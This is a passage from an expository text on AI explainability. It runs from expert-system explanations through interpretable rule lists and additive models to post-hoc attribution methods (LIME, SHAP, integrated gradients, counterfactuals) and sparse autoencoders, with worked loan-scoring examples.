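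Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems* shows how several of the other requirements work in practice. An adviser built with EES recommends replacing the command setq with setf in a user's program. When the user asks why, the adviser answers that the change makes the program easier to maintain. The user asks "Why?" again. MYCIN would move up to the next goal and explain why it was trying to make the program easier to maintain. The EES adviser takes the question as most people would, as asking why this particular change helps, because it keeps a record of how it constructed its previous answer. It explains that setf works with any "generalized variable", while setq works only with simple variables. When the user asks what a generalized variable is, the adviser gives a definition, and when the user responds "Huh?", it gives examples.

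Some researchers doubted that explanations should follow the system's own reasoning so closely. Lacave and Díez describe the work of Michael Wick and colleagues, who observed that people explaining how they solved a problem skip many of the steps and sometimes add arguments they didn't use to solve it. Their system, REX, uses clues from an expert system's reasoning and a separate body of knowledge to build a new argument for the same conclusion. This argument may well be easier to follow. But if it relies on facts that the expert system never used, it justifies the answer without showing how the system reached it, and a user who takes it for the system's rationale will be misled.

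Neither approach caught on widely. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues objected that REX had to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. They also reported that developers were slow to adopt frameworks like EES because writing down abstract principles was extra work that didn't seem to help with the system's main job. In *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, Tong found that almost all commercial tools for building expert systems had copied MYCIN's traces, and that most used stored text to explain the rules. In 2004, Lacave and Díez judged that most expert systems of the day gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

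### What a self-explaining system needs

This work suggests that any system needs four things to explain itself well. The design of a theory-driven system more or less provides two of them.

To explain a conclusion, a system needs a record of what determined it. Programmers who write a system's steps can have it save them, as MYCIN did with its tree of goals, but they still have to make the record complete. For example, the order of MYCIN's rules affected which question it asked first, but its answers to WHY never mentioned that order.

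The system also needs a way to derive the explanation from that record. This is fairly easy when every step already has a name and a meaning, and MYCIN did it with templates for 60 components. Developers lose this advantage if they use stored text instead.

A rule-based system does not automatically contain the reasons behind its steps. A program can apply a rule about tetracycline without containing anything about the drug's effect on teeth. Someone has to supply the reasons and connect them to the steps they support. For XPLAIN, this meant building a causal model of the heart and a program that could write programs.

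A theory-driven system does not automatically use terms that its users understand either, because programmers choose the labels for its quantities. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and junior doctors try out the Digitalis Advisor and ask questions aloud. When the program asked whether a patient's renal function was stable, one of them hesitated because the patient's kidney function was abnormal but not changing. Swartout, who was in the room, said that this counted as stable. XPLAIN could not have cleared this up, because it could not recognise that a user might understand a word differently. EES can define its terms when asked, if a developer has written the definitions.

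## Learned models that people can read directly

MYCIN could display its reasoning because people had written its rules, but training can also produce readable rules. Developers choose a form that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules, and the training procedure searches for the model of that form that best fits the data. The result is an inherently interpretable model, which is its own explanation.

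### Rule lists and decision trees

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that learns such lists. They ran it on the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. One of the lists it found has three rules and a default:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
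2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

For a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, Rule 1 does not apply and Rule 2 does, so the model predicts a new charge and stops. Those two steps are its whole rationale. The list also provides a counterfactual, since with one prior offence she would have reached the last line, which predicts no new charge. However, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, Rule 2 comes without a reason. It is in the list because it fitted the Florida records.

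A decision tree is a more general form, in which the answer to each question determines the next question. Most programs for learning trees are "greedy": they add whichever question helps most at that moment and never reconsider the tree as a whole. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that such a program might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, instead looks for the list with the lowest value of

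(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so for each partial list CORELS calculates a total that no completion of it could beat. If the best list found so far already beats that total, CORELS discards the partial list and all its completions. Once it has searched or discarded every list, it has proved that no list built from the same candidate conditions has a better total on the training data.

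### Points and curves

A scoring system adds up points and converts the total into a probability. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. Rudin gives a learned example that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It has five lines, each adding or subtracting one point. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, as does having two or more prior arrests, while being 40 or older subtracts one. Someone released at 45 with no prior arrests scores −1, a risk of 11.9 per cent, and someone released at 20 with no prior arrests scores 1, a risk of 50 per cent. The training procedure considered only whole numbers of points from −10 to 10 and, like CORELS, penalised each extra line.

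The toy lending formula also adds up contributions, but it treats every extra thousand dollars of debt alike. A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible because it learns a curve for each input:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the inputs, such as income and debts, and each f is a curve that converts one input into a contribution. β₀ is a constant starting value, y is the prediction, and g puts the prediction on a suitable scale. When y is a probability, g(y) is usually log(y/(1 − y)), the logarithm of the odds. A reader can plot the curves to see what each input contributed to a decision. These contributions are exact because they are the numbers the model adds up.

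The curve for debts can't depend on income, so some GAMs also include terms for pairs of inputs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, trained a small model of this kind to predict who survived the Titanic sinking. For one passenger, the model started from −0.010. It added 0.005 for class and sex, −2.012 for age and class, and 0.097 for sex and the number of siblings or spouses aboard. The total, about −1.92, corresponds to a 13 per cent chance of survival, and the passenger died. Nearly all of the prediction came from the term for age and class, which strongly lowers the total for adults in the lower class.

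### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

All of these models need inputs that are meaningful to a person. A single pixel of a photograph is not, so a curve showing its contribution would be useless. A concept bottleneck model handles images in two stages. First, a neural network converts the image into scores for concepts that people have named in advance, such as "black wingtips" or "hooked beak". Then a small readable model, such as a weighted sum, predicts a bird's species from those scores alone. A birdwatcher can see which concepts led to the prediction, and can correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes.

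However, a concept's score can also carry information about things other than that concept. Suppose two species of gull both have black wingtips and differ only in leg colour, which is not a named concept. With accurate yes-or-no scores, the second stage could not tell the gulls apart. But if developers train both stages together and reward correct species predictions, the network may learn to score black wingtips at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second stage can classify any gull scoring above 0.94 as the second species. The explanation would then cite the wingtips even though the answer depended on leg colour.

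This is called concept leakage, and it resembles the problem Jacovi and Goldberg found with highlighted words, where the position of the highlighting could reveal the answer. Leakage can occur without joint training, because a network trained only to recognise wingtips may still be more confident about the wingtips of one species than those of the other.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the fine gradations, but the network may still make different mistakes on different species, and the second stage can learn from those mistakes. A stricter remedy is to train the second stage on correct, human-supplied concept labels instead of the network's scores, so that it cannot learn a hidden code. The model then loses any accuracy it gained from leakage. In the example, it can no longer tell the two gulls apart until someone adds leg colour to the list of concepts.

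### DARPA's chart

Many researchers have assumed that readable models must be less accurate. The best-known chart of this supposed trade-off, from Gunning's 2016 slides for DARPA, plots prediction accuracy against explainability. It shows deep learning as accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees as easy to explain but less accurate. Other techniques of the time, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees) and Bayesian networks, lie in between. DARPA hoped to make all of them more explainable without losing accuracy. It proposed modifying deep networks to learn explainable features, developing more structured models, and inferring an explainable model from the behaviour of an opaque one.

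The slides label the chart's explainability axis "notional", and the chart has no units, dataset or test scores. Rudin objects that it still looks like the result of an experiment, and questions whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a 1984 decision-tree program with a 2018 deep network.

When the programme ended, DARPA's managers qualified the assumption behind the chart, reporting evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations as well as answers gives it extra guidance, which encourages it to learn a better representation of the world. They did not expect this to work in every case, and such training does not make a network readable.

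### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that developers should stop trying to explain black boxes for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, and use interpretable models instead. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

The first argument for models that people can read directly is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box. If it matched the black box on every case, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches on 90 per cent of cases is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and a defendant cannot know whether hers is one of them. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may give the wrong reasons. In the crime data Rudin has studied, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a rule predicting that people will be arrested "because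 they are black" could approximate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

A readable model avoids these problems, but it also has to be accurate. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Angelino and colleagues compared it with short rule lists produced by CORELS on 6,907 of the Broward County records. The rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a negligible difference. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

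The comparison with COMPAS does not show that simple models can match complex ones in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The rule lists also matched random forests on the same data, which is more relevant evidence.

The COMPAS survey is so long that if the people filling it in get 1 per cent of the answers wrong, more than half of all completed surveys will contain at least one mistake.

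The rule lists were not obviously fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white defendants. With the rule lists, Angelino and colleagues could at least identify a likely cause. The lists rely on age and prior offences, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and have longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

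Rudin argues that accurate, readable models should exist because many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture and may not hold for every dataset.

A readable model may be one of many that would have done as well. Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. Most of the resulting lists predict no new charge for a 24-year-old with two prior offences, but about three of the ten contain an extra rule that predicts one. Each list would faithfully explain its own prediction, but the defendant's result would depend on which records the developers left out.

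Rudin adds that reading a model can help people make it more accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

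### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data, where each row is a case and each column has a clear meaning. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 such datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

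*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets. The papers favoured neural networks on 27 per cent of the datasets and GAMs on 19 per cent, reported a tie on 9 per cent, and gave no clear verdict on 46 per cent. But the datasets were mostly small, with a median of 1,400 cases and seven inputs, and most of the networks whose depth was reported had a single hidden layer. Neural networks tended to do better on the larger datasets, although their advantage shrank over the years.

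The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies widely between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, for seven datasets. On five of them, either a single decision tree or logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) came within 0.05 of XGBoost, a popular black box that adds up the outputs of many trees. On the other two, the better of these simple models scored 0.844 against XGBoost's 0.942, and 0.448 against 0.638. A neural network that the paper classes as fully interpretable beat the simple models on both, with 0.878 and 0.634.

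Koike's tests on bicycle rentals suggest that such gaps can arise when inputs interact strongly, as they do in this dataset, because a GAM with one curve per input can't represent interactions. That GAM had a typical error of 99.8, compared with 141.9 for a linear formula. Adding terms for pairs of inputs cut the error to 49.4, not far from the 40.6 achieved by the better of two black-box models.

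The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, the best methods were generally explainable boosting machines, which are a type of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For predicting categories, no method was reliably ahead, so a developer would have to try several. Methods that enforce simplicity took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues did not rank the methods by interpretability because they knew of no objective way to compare it across such different models. DARPA's chart would need such a measure for its explainability axis.

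### Size, opaque features, images and language

A model can have a readable form and still be too large to read. An explainable boosting machine with 21 inputs can have 21 curves and 105 graphs of input pairs at the default settings of the software Koike used. Koike also found that some of the learned curves were too irregular to interpret. Restricting each pair to a single smooth hill or valley, and using only 15 pairs, made the model easier to inspect but raised its error on the bicycle rental dataset from 49.4 to 66.0.

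Size matters less for explaining a single decision. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 endpoints reaches each one after ten yes-or-no questions, so a rejected applicant could follow her own path even though nobody could understand the whole tree.

A readable formula does not help much if its inputs are opaque. Suppose the bank's formula subtracts points for a poor "stability index" that the bank buys from another company. The applicant can see exactly how many points she lost, but not what the index measures or why hers is low. Concept bottleneck models have the same weakness, because the network that detects the concepts is still opaque.

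Rudin's proposal for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. It might identify a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has stored, and these resemblances determine the answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But training determined what counts as a resemblance, and the user can't tell whether two heads matched because of their colour, their shape or the lighting.

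Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, accept Rudin's case for tabular data but doubt that it extends to images and sound, where opaque models perform better. Readable models are even harder to build for language. A readable formula can sort reviews into good and bad by counting words, but no rule list or additive model can summarise a contract or hold a conversation as a large language model can. Sokol and Flach also note that many opaque systems are already in use. Explaining those systems without replacing them means adding explanations afterwards.

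## Explaining a finished model by its inputs

A post-hoc explanation of a single decision is often a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

A new loan model, small enough to check by hand, can show how four post-hoc methods work. It has three yes-or-no features. I is 1 if the applicant's income is high, D is 1 if her debts are low, and E is 1 if she has had the same employer for five years. The model computes

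score = 10 + 20I + 10D + 30ID,

and the bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more. E has no effect. High income alone gives a score of 30 and low debt alone gives 20, but an applicant with both scores 70 because the last term adds a 30-point bonus. Ana has all three features, so she scores 70 and gets her loan.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. For Ana, it works as follows:

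1. LIME creates variations of her application by switching some of her 1s to 0s.
2. It runs the bank's model on each variation and records the score.
3. It gives each variation a weight, which is smaller the more the variation differs from her real application.
4. It finds the weighted sum of the features that best matches the recorded scores. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

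Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the bank's model, z runs over the variations, π(z) is a variation's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

Suppose LIME tries all eight combinations of the three features, applies no penalty, and divides a variation's weight by four for each feature it switches off. The best fit is then −9.2 + 44I + 34D. This formula correctly omits E, which doesn't matter. However, it gives Ana 68.8 points instead of 70, because a plain sum cannot reproduce the bonus for having both advantages.

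The coefficients also depend on the weights. If all eight combinations count equally, the coefficients are 35 and 25. If distant variations count for almost nothing, the coefficients approach 50 and 40, the points Ana would lose if she lost just one advantage. The bank's model does not determine which weighting is right.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the "Atheism" class.

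LIME can only find causes that its variations of the input can represent. For images, it greys out patches of the picture, so it could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". When there are too many variations to try, LIME chooses them at random, so its explanation can change from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's attributions for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as those of SHAP, the method described next.

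### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which treats features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

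To do this, the user has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose an absent feature is set to 0, so the baseline is an applicant who scores 10. If Ana's income is added first, it adds 20 points and low debt then adds 40. In the opposite order, low debt adds 10 and income adds 50. Income therefore gets (20 + 50)/2 = 35, low debt gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25, and E gets 0. These add up to 60, the difference between Ana's score and the baseline's.

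The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions and the baseline score sum exactly to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's 68.8 violates the first property. Lundberg and Lee also worked out which weights would make LIME's fitting procedure return Shapley values. A model with 20 features has over a million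 groups of features to try, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The proof does not determine which baseline to use. Ben has the same high income as Ana, but his debts are high and he has just changed jobs. He scores 30, and the bank refuses him. With Ben as the baseline, Ana's Shapley values are 0 for income, 40 for low debt and 0 for E.

Both sets of values are correct. The first explains why Ana scored higher than someone with none of her advantages, and the second why she scored higher than Ben. An attribution is always relative to a comparison, so the bank has to state which one it used. If it tells Ana only that income was the most important factor, she can't tell whether income explains why she got a loan and Ben didn't.

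### Integrated gradients

Neural networks for images may have tens of thousands of inputs, which makes Shapley values slow to compute. A faster starting point is the gradient, which measures, for each input, how fast the output changes when that input rises slightly.

Gradients can be misleading measures of how much an input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit, even though it produced the whole rise.

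Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, then multiplies it by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

To apply this to Ana, let the features take values between 0 and 1. When income and low debt are both at α, the slope for income is 20 + 30α and the slope for low debt is 10 + 30α. The slopes average 35 and 25 from α = 0 to α = 1, the same as her Shapley values from that baseline.

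The two methods can give different results. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between the baseline and the input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

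"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies integrated gradients by their mathematical properties because the researchers could not devise an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test input. A later section covers tests that delete inputs or randomise the model. Integrated gradients need only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but they don't work on models without useful gradients, such as decision trees. The results also depend on the baseline, which for images is often a black picture. Any pixel that is black in the actual image then gets exactly zero attribution, even if the network recognised a panther by its dark fur.

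### Counterfactual explanations

Ben may care less about how his 30 points break down than about what would have got him the loan. That calls for a counterfactual, ideally one that makes the smallest change needed to reverse the decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write this as a search for the change v that achieves

minimum ‖v‖ such that decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x).

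Ben's score would stay at 30 if he had five years with one employer and would fall to 10 if his income were lower. It would rise to 70 if he cut his debt, so cutting his debt is his counterfactual. Carl has none of the three advantages and would score only 20 if he cut his debt, so he also needs a higher income.

With real sums of money, someone also has to define "smallest", for example by deciding whether £6,000 less debt is a smaller change than £10,000 more income. Practical software often uses a shortcut search, which finds a change that works but may not be the smallest. A counterfactual also assumes that nothing else changes. If Ben pays off his debts by selling the business that provides his income, he will score 20 and the bank will refuse him again.

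### Impossible inputs and correlated features

Most of these methods run the model on artificial cases. Suppose that in the bank's records, everyone with a high income has had the same employer for five years and nobody else has, so E always equals I. SHAP software may still run the model on an applicant with a high income and a new job. The toy formula gives this applicant a sensible score, but a neural network trained without any such applicants could give almost any score, and that score would be used to calculate the attribution.

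One remedy is to fill in absent features with values that are realistic given the features present. Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes and, within each income group, half have low debts. The average score is 32.5, and Ana is 37.5 points above it. If the software draws values for absent features without regard to the ones present, it assigns 21.25 points to income, 16.25 to low debt and none to E. If it draws realistic values, it assigns 10 to income, 17.5 to low debt and 10 to E. The formula ignores E, but E gets credit because the applicant's income can be inferred from it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

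This matters when people use attributions to look for discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can divide the credit between a protected attribute, such as sex, and other features that correlate with it, which makes the model's use of the attribute harder to see. A dishonest company could also connect the explanation software to a harmless substitute model, so that the explanations faithfully describe a model the company doesn't use.

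Correlation also makes feature rankings unstable. If two correlated features have equal effects, separate training runs may produce equally accurate models that rely more on different features. In simulations of this situation, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that the ranking of the two features flipped nearly half the time with both versions of SHAP it tested.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also reports that tree-based and linear models get systematically different attributions even when their predictions are identical. Exact SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs, so these models presumably give different outputs on the artificial cases SHAP uses.

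### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal for which one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against.

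Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered (a correlation of 0.90), but the pixel-by-pixel correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method was 0.001.

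In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Relying on intuition could favour an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

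Some of this disagreement is harmless. Ana's two sets of Shapley values rank income and debt differently because they were computed to answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a ten-item checklist of the assumptions that researchers should report. Reporting them would resolve Ana's case, but it would not reduce LIME's random variation.

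*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would reduce confusion for practitioners, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### An impossibility theorem

Even with one agreed method and baseline, an attribution may not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, giving 10 to someone with no income and 70 to someone who earns £50,000. If the baseline is zero income, any method whose attributions add up to the difference between these two scores must give income +60. But the score might rise steadily with income, or it might peak at 80 for people who earn £40,000 and then fall. The attribution is +60 in both cases, although a raise would help the applicant in the first and hurt her in the second.

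Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. If the model is a plain sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature also gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients both have these properties.
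- The baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a large class whose members can bend freely outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks can.
- The user has only the attribution to go on.

Under these conditions, take any two ways the model might behave near the case, such as rising or falling with income. No rule for telling them apart can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. In the paper's terms,

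specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

For example, a rule that is guaranteed to detect a falling score at least 80 per cent of the time will be right at most 20 per cent of the time for some models with a rising score.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

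Despite the theorem, Ana's Shapley values of 35 and 25 correctly divide up her 60 points. The mistake is to use them to predict what would happen if her income or debts changed. Attributions do support such predictions when the model is linear, and gradients support them for very small changes.

A more direct approach is to change the input and run the model again. The bank needs only one run to find out whether cutting Ben's debt would get him a loan, but other questions take many more. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's sensitivity to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, with over 90 per cent probability and no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change as its input changes, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

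### Adding a guarantee about the model

Günther and colleagues suggest a partial solution that depends on what the user knows about the model. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other cases more than the prediction alone does. They prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. These methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that its trees are shallow or its slopes are limited.

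Suppose an applicant scores 45, five points short of approval, and the gradient at her current income is 2 points per extra £1,000. She can't predict the effect of a £5,000 raise from this alone, because the slope could change immediately. But if the bank guarantees that the slope never changes by more than 0.1 per £1,000, her new score will be at least 45 + (2 × 5) − (0.1/2 × 5²) = 53.75, which is enough for approval if nothing else changes.

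Someone has to show that such a guarantee holds, which may be difficult for a large network. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. The result gives some support to Rudin's case for readable models. But a network's output can change smoothly with its inputs even when the network is far too large to read, so explanations added afterwards could still be useful.

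### Explanations with a proof

Logic-based methods prove which features are enough to produce a decision. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee.

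Ana's abductive explanation is high income and low debt. Together they guarantee approval whoever her employer is, and neither is enough alone. Ben's explanation is high debt, because nobody with high debt can score more than 30.

Carl has two abductive explanations, low income and high debt. Each guarantees his refusal on its own; with low income, for example, the highest possible score is 20. A program can find one of them by starting with all three features fixed and releasing them one at a time, as long as refusal remains guaranteed. It can release E and then I, but it must keep D fixed because an applicant with nothing fixed could score 70. This leaves high debt as the explanation. If the program tried D before I, it would find low income instead. It must test each release with the earlier ones still in effect, because I and D are each safe to release alone but not together.

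*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that checking whether a set of features is sufficient is NP-complete for a neural network, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Finding a minimal set takes about as many of these checks as the network has inputs.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by computing safe limits on the network's output instead of exact values, so it can release many pixels at once. It produced the first abductive explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on a standard set of small photographs. The guarantee still holds, but the set may include pixels that an exact method would release. The guarantee also covers only limited changes to the other pixels, so a different picture in the rest of the frame could still change the answer.

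Covering every possible value also means that the guarantee has to hold for combinations that never occur in practice, so the explanation may list features that no real case would need. For an image, even a minimal set is only a list of pixels. A doctor who learns that 300 particular pixels guarantee the diagnosis "pneumonia" still has to work out what the network detected in them.

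## Reading the computation inside a neural network

To find out what the network detected in those pixels, researchers have to look at its activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe a network's internal computation in terms that people can understand. Saving the activations is easy, but they are unlabeled, so most of the work is finding out what they stand for.

### Neurons and directions

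The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This is difficult because many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, some neurons in image models fire for clusters as unrelated as "poetry" and "dice". The same post cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

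A network can distinguish concepts without giving each one its own neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons. A clear picture of a cat produces the activations (3, 4), and a clear picture of a car produces (4, −3). The first neuron responds to both, so it has no simple label. But the activations for a cat are always in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8, and those for a car are always in the proportion 0.8 to −0.6. Researchers call such a pattern a feature direction.

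If the picture contains both a cat and a car, the patterns add up to (7, 1). The next layer can still recover the cat's strength, as (0.6 × 7) + (0.8 × 1) = 5, and the car's, as (0.8 × 7) − (0.6 × 1) = 5. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives a real example, in which a network's activations for an elephant plus its activations for a pink ball come close to its activations for an image containing both.

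These two directions don't interfere because they are at right angles. With only two neurons, no third direction is at right angles to both, so a third concept has to overlap with at least one of them. If a clear boat produces (5, 0), the cat calculation gives 3 even though there is no cat. Representing more concepts than there are neurons is called superposition. A large layer has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, so the interference can be small, especially if few of the concepts appear at once.

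### Sparse autoencoders

The activations (5, 0) could mean a clear boat, or a cat of strength 3 together with a car of strength 4. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that settles such cases in favour of the simpler reading. Its input is a layer's activations, x. It converts them into a long list of feature strengths, aᵢ, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from those strengths. Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of text, typically to minimise something like

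‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and λ is a price on using features. Both readings of (5, 0) rebuild it perfectly, but the boat costs 5λ and the cat and car together cost 7λ. Training finds the directions as well as the strengths, so nobody has to list the concepts in advance.

The features come without labels, so a researcher or another AI model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The method misses any part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists further problems: some features never activate, some duplicate each other, some concepts split across several features, and a second training run may produce different features. Because the features can change between runs, it is hard to treat them as simply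 the network's own concepts. Researchers also run controls on networks with random weights, which a later section covers.

Even a perfect list of features would show only which concepts were present at one point in the computation, not what the network did with them.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features affect later features and eventually the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version described here. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

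A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. The researchers trained a replacement for these blocks of neurons, which has 30 million features for Haiku. Only a few features are active at a time, as in a sparse autoencoder, but the replacement is trained to produce the neurons' output from their input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given.

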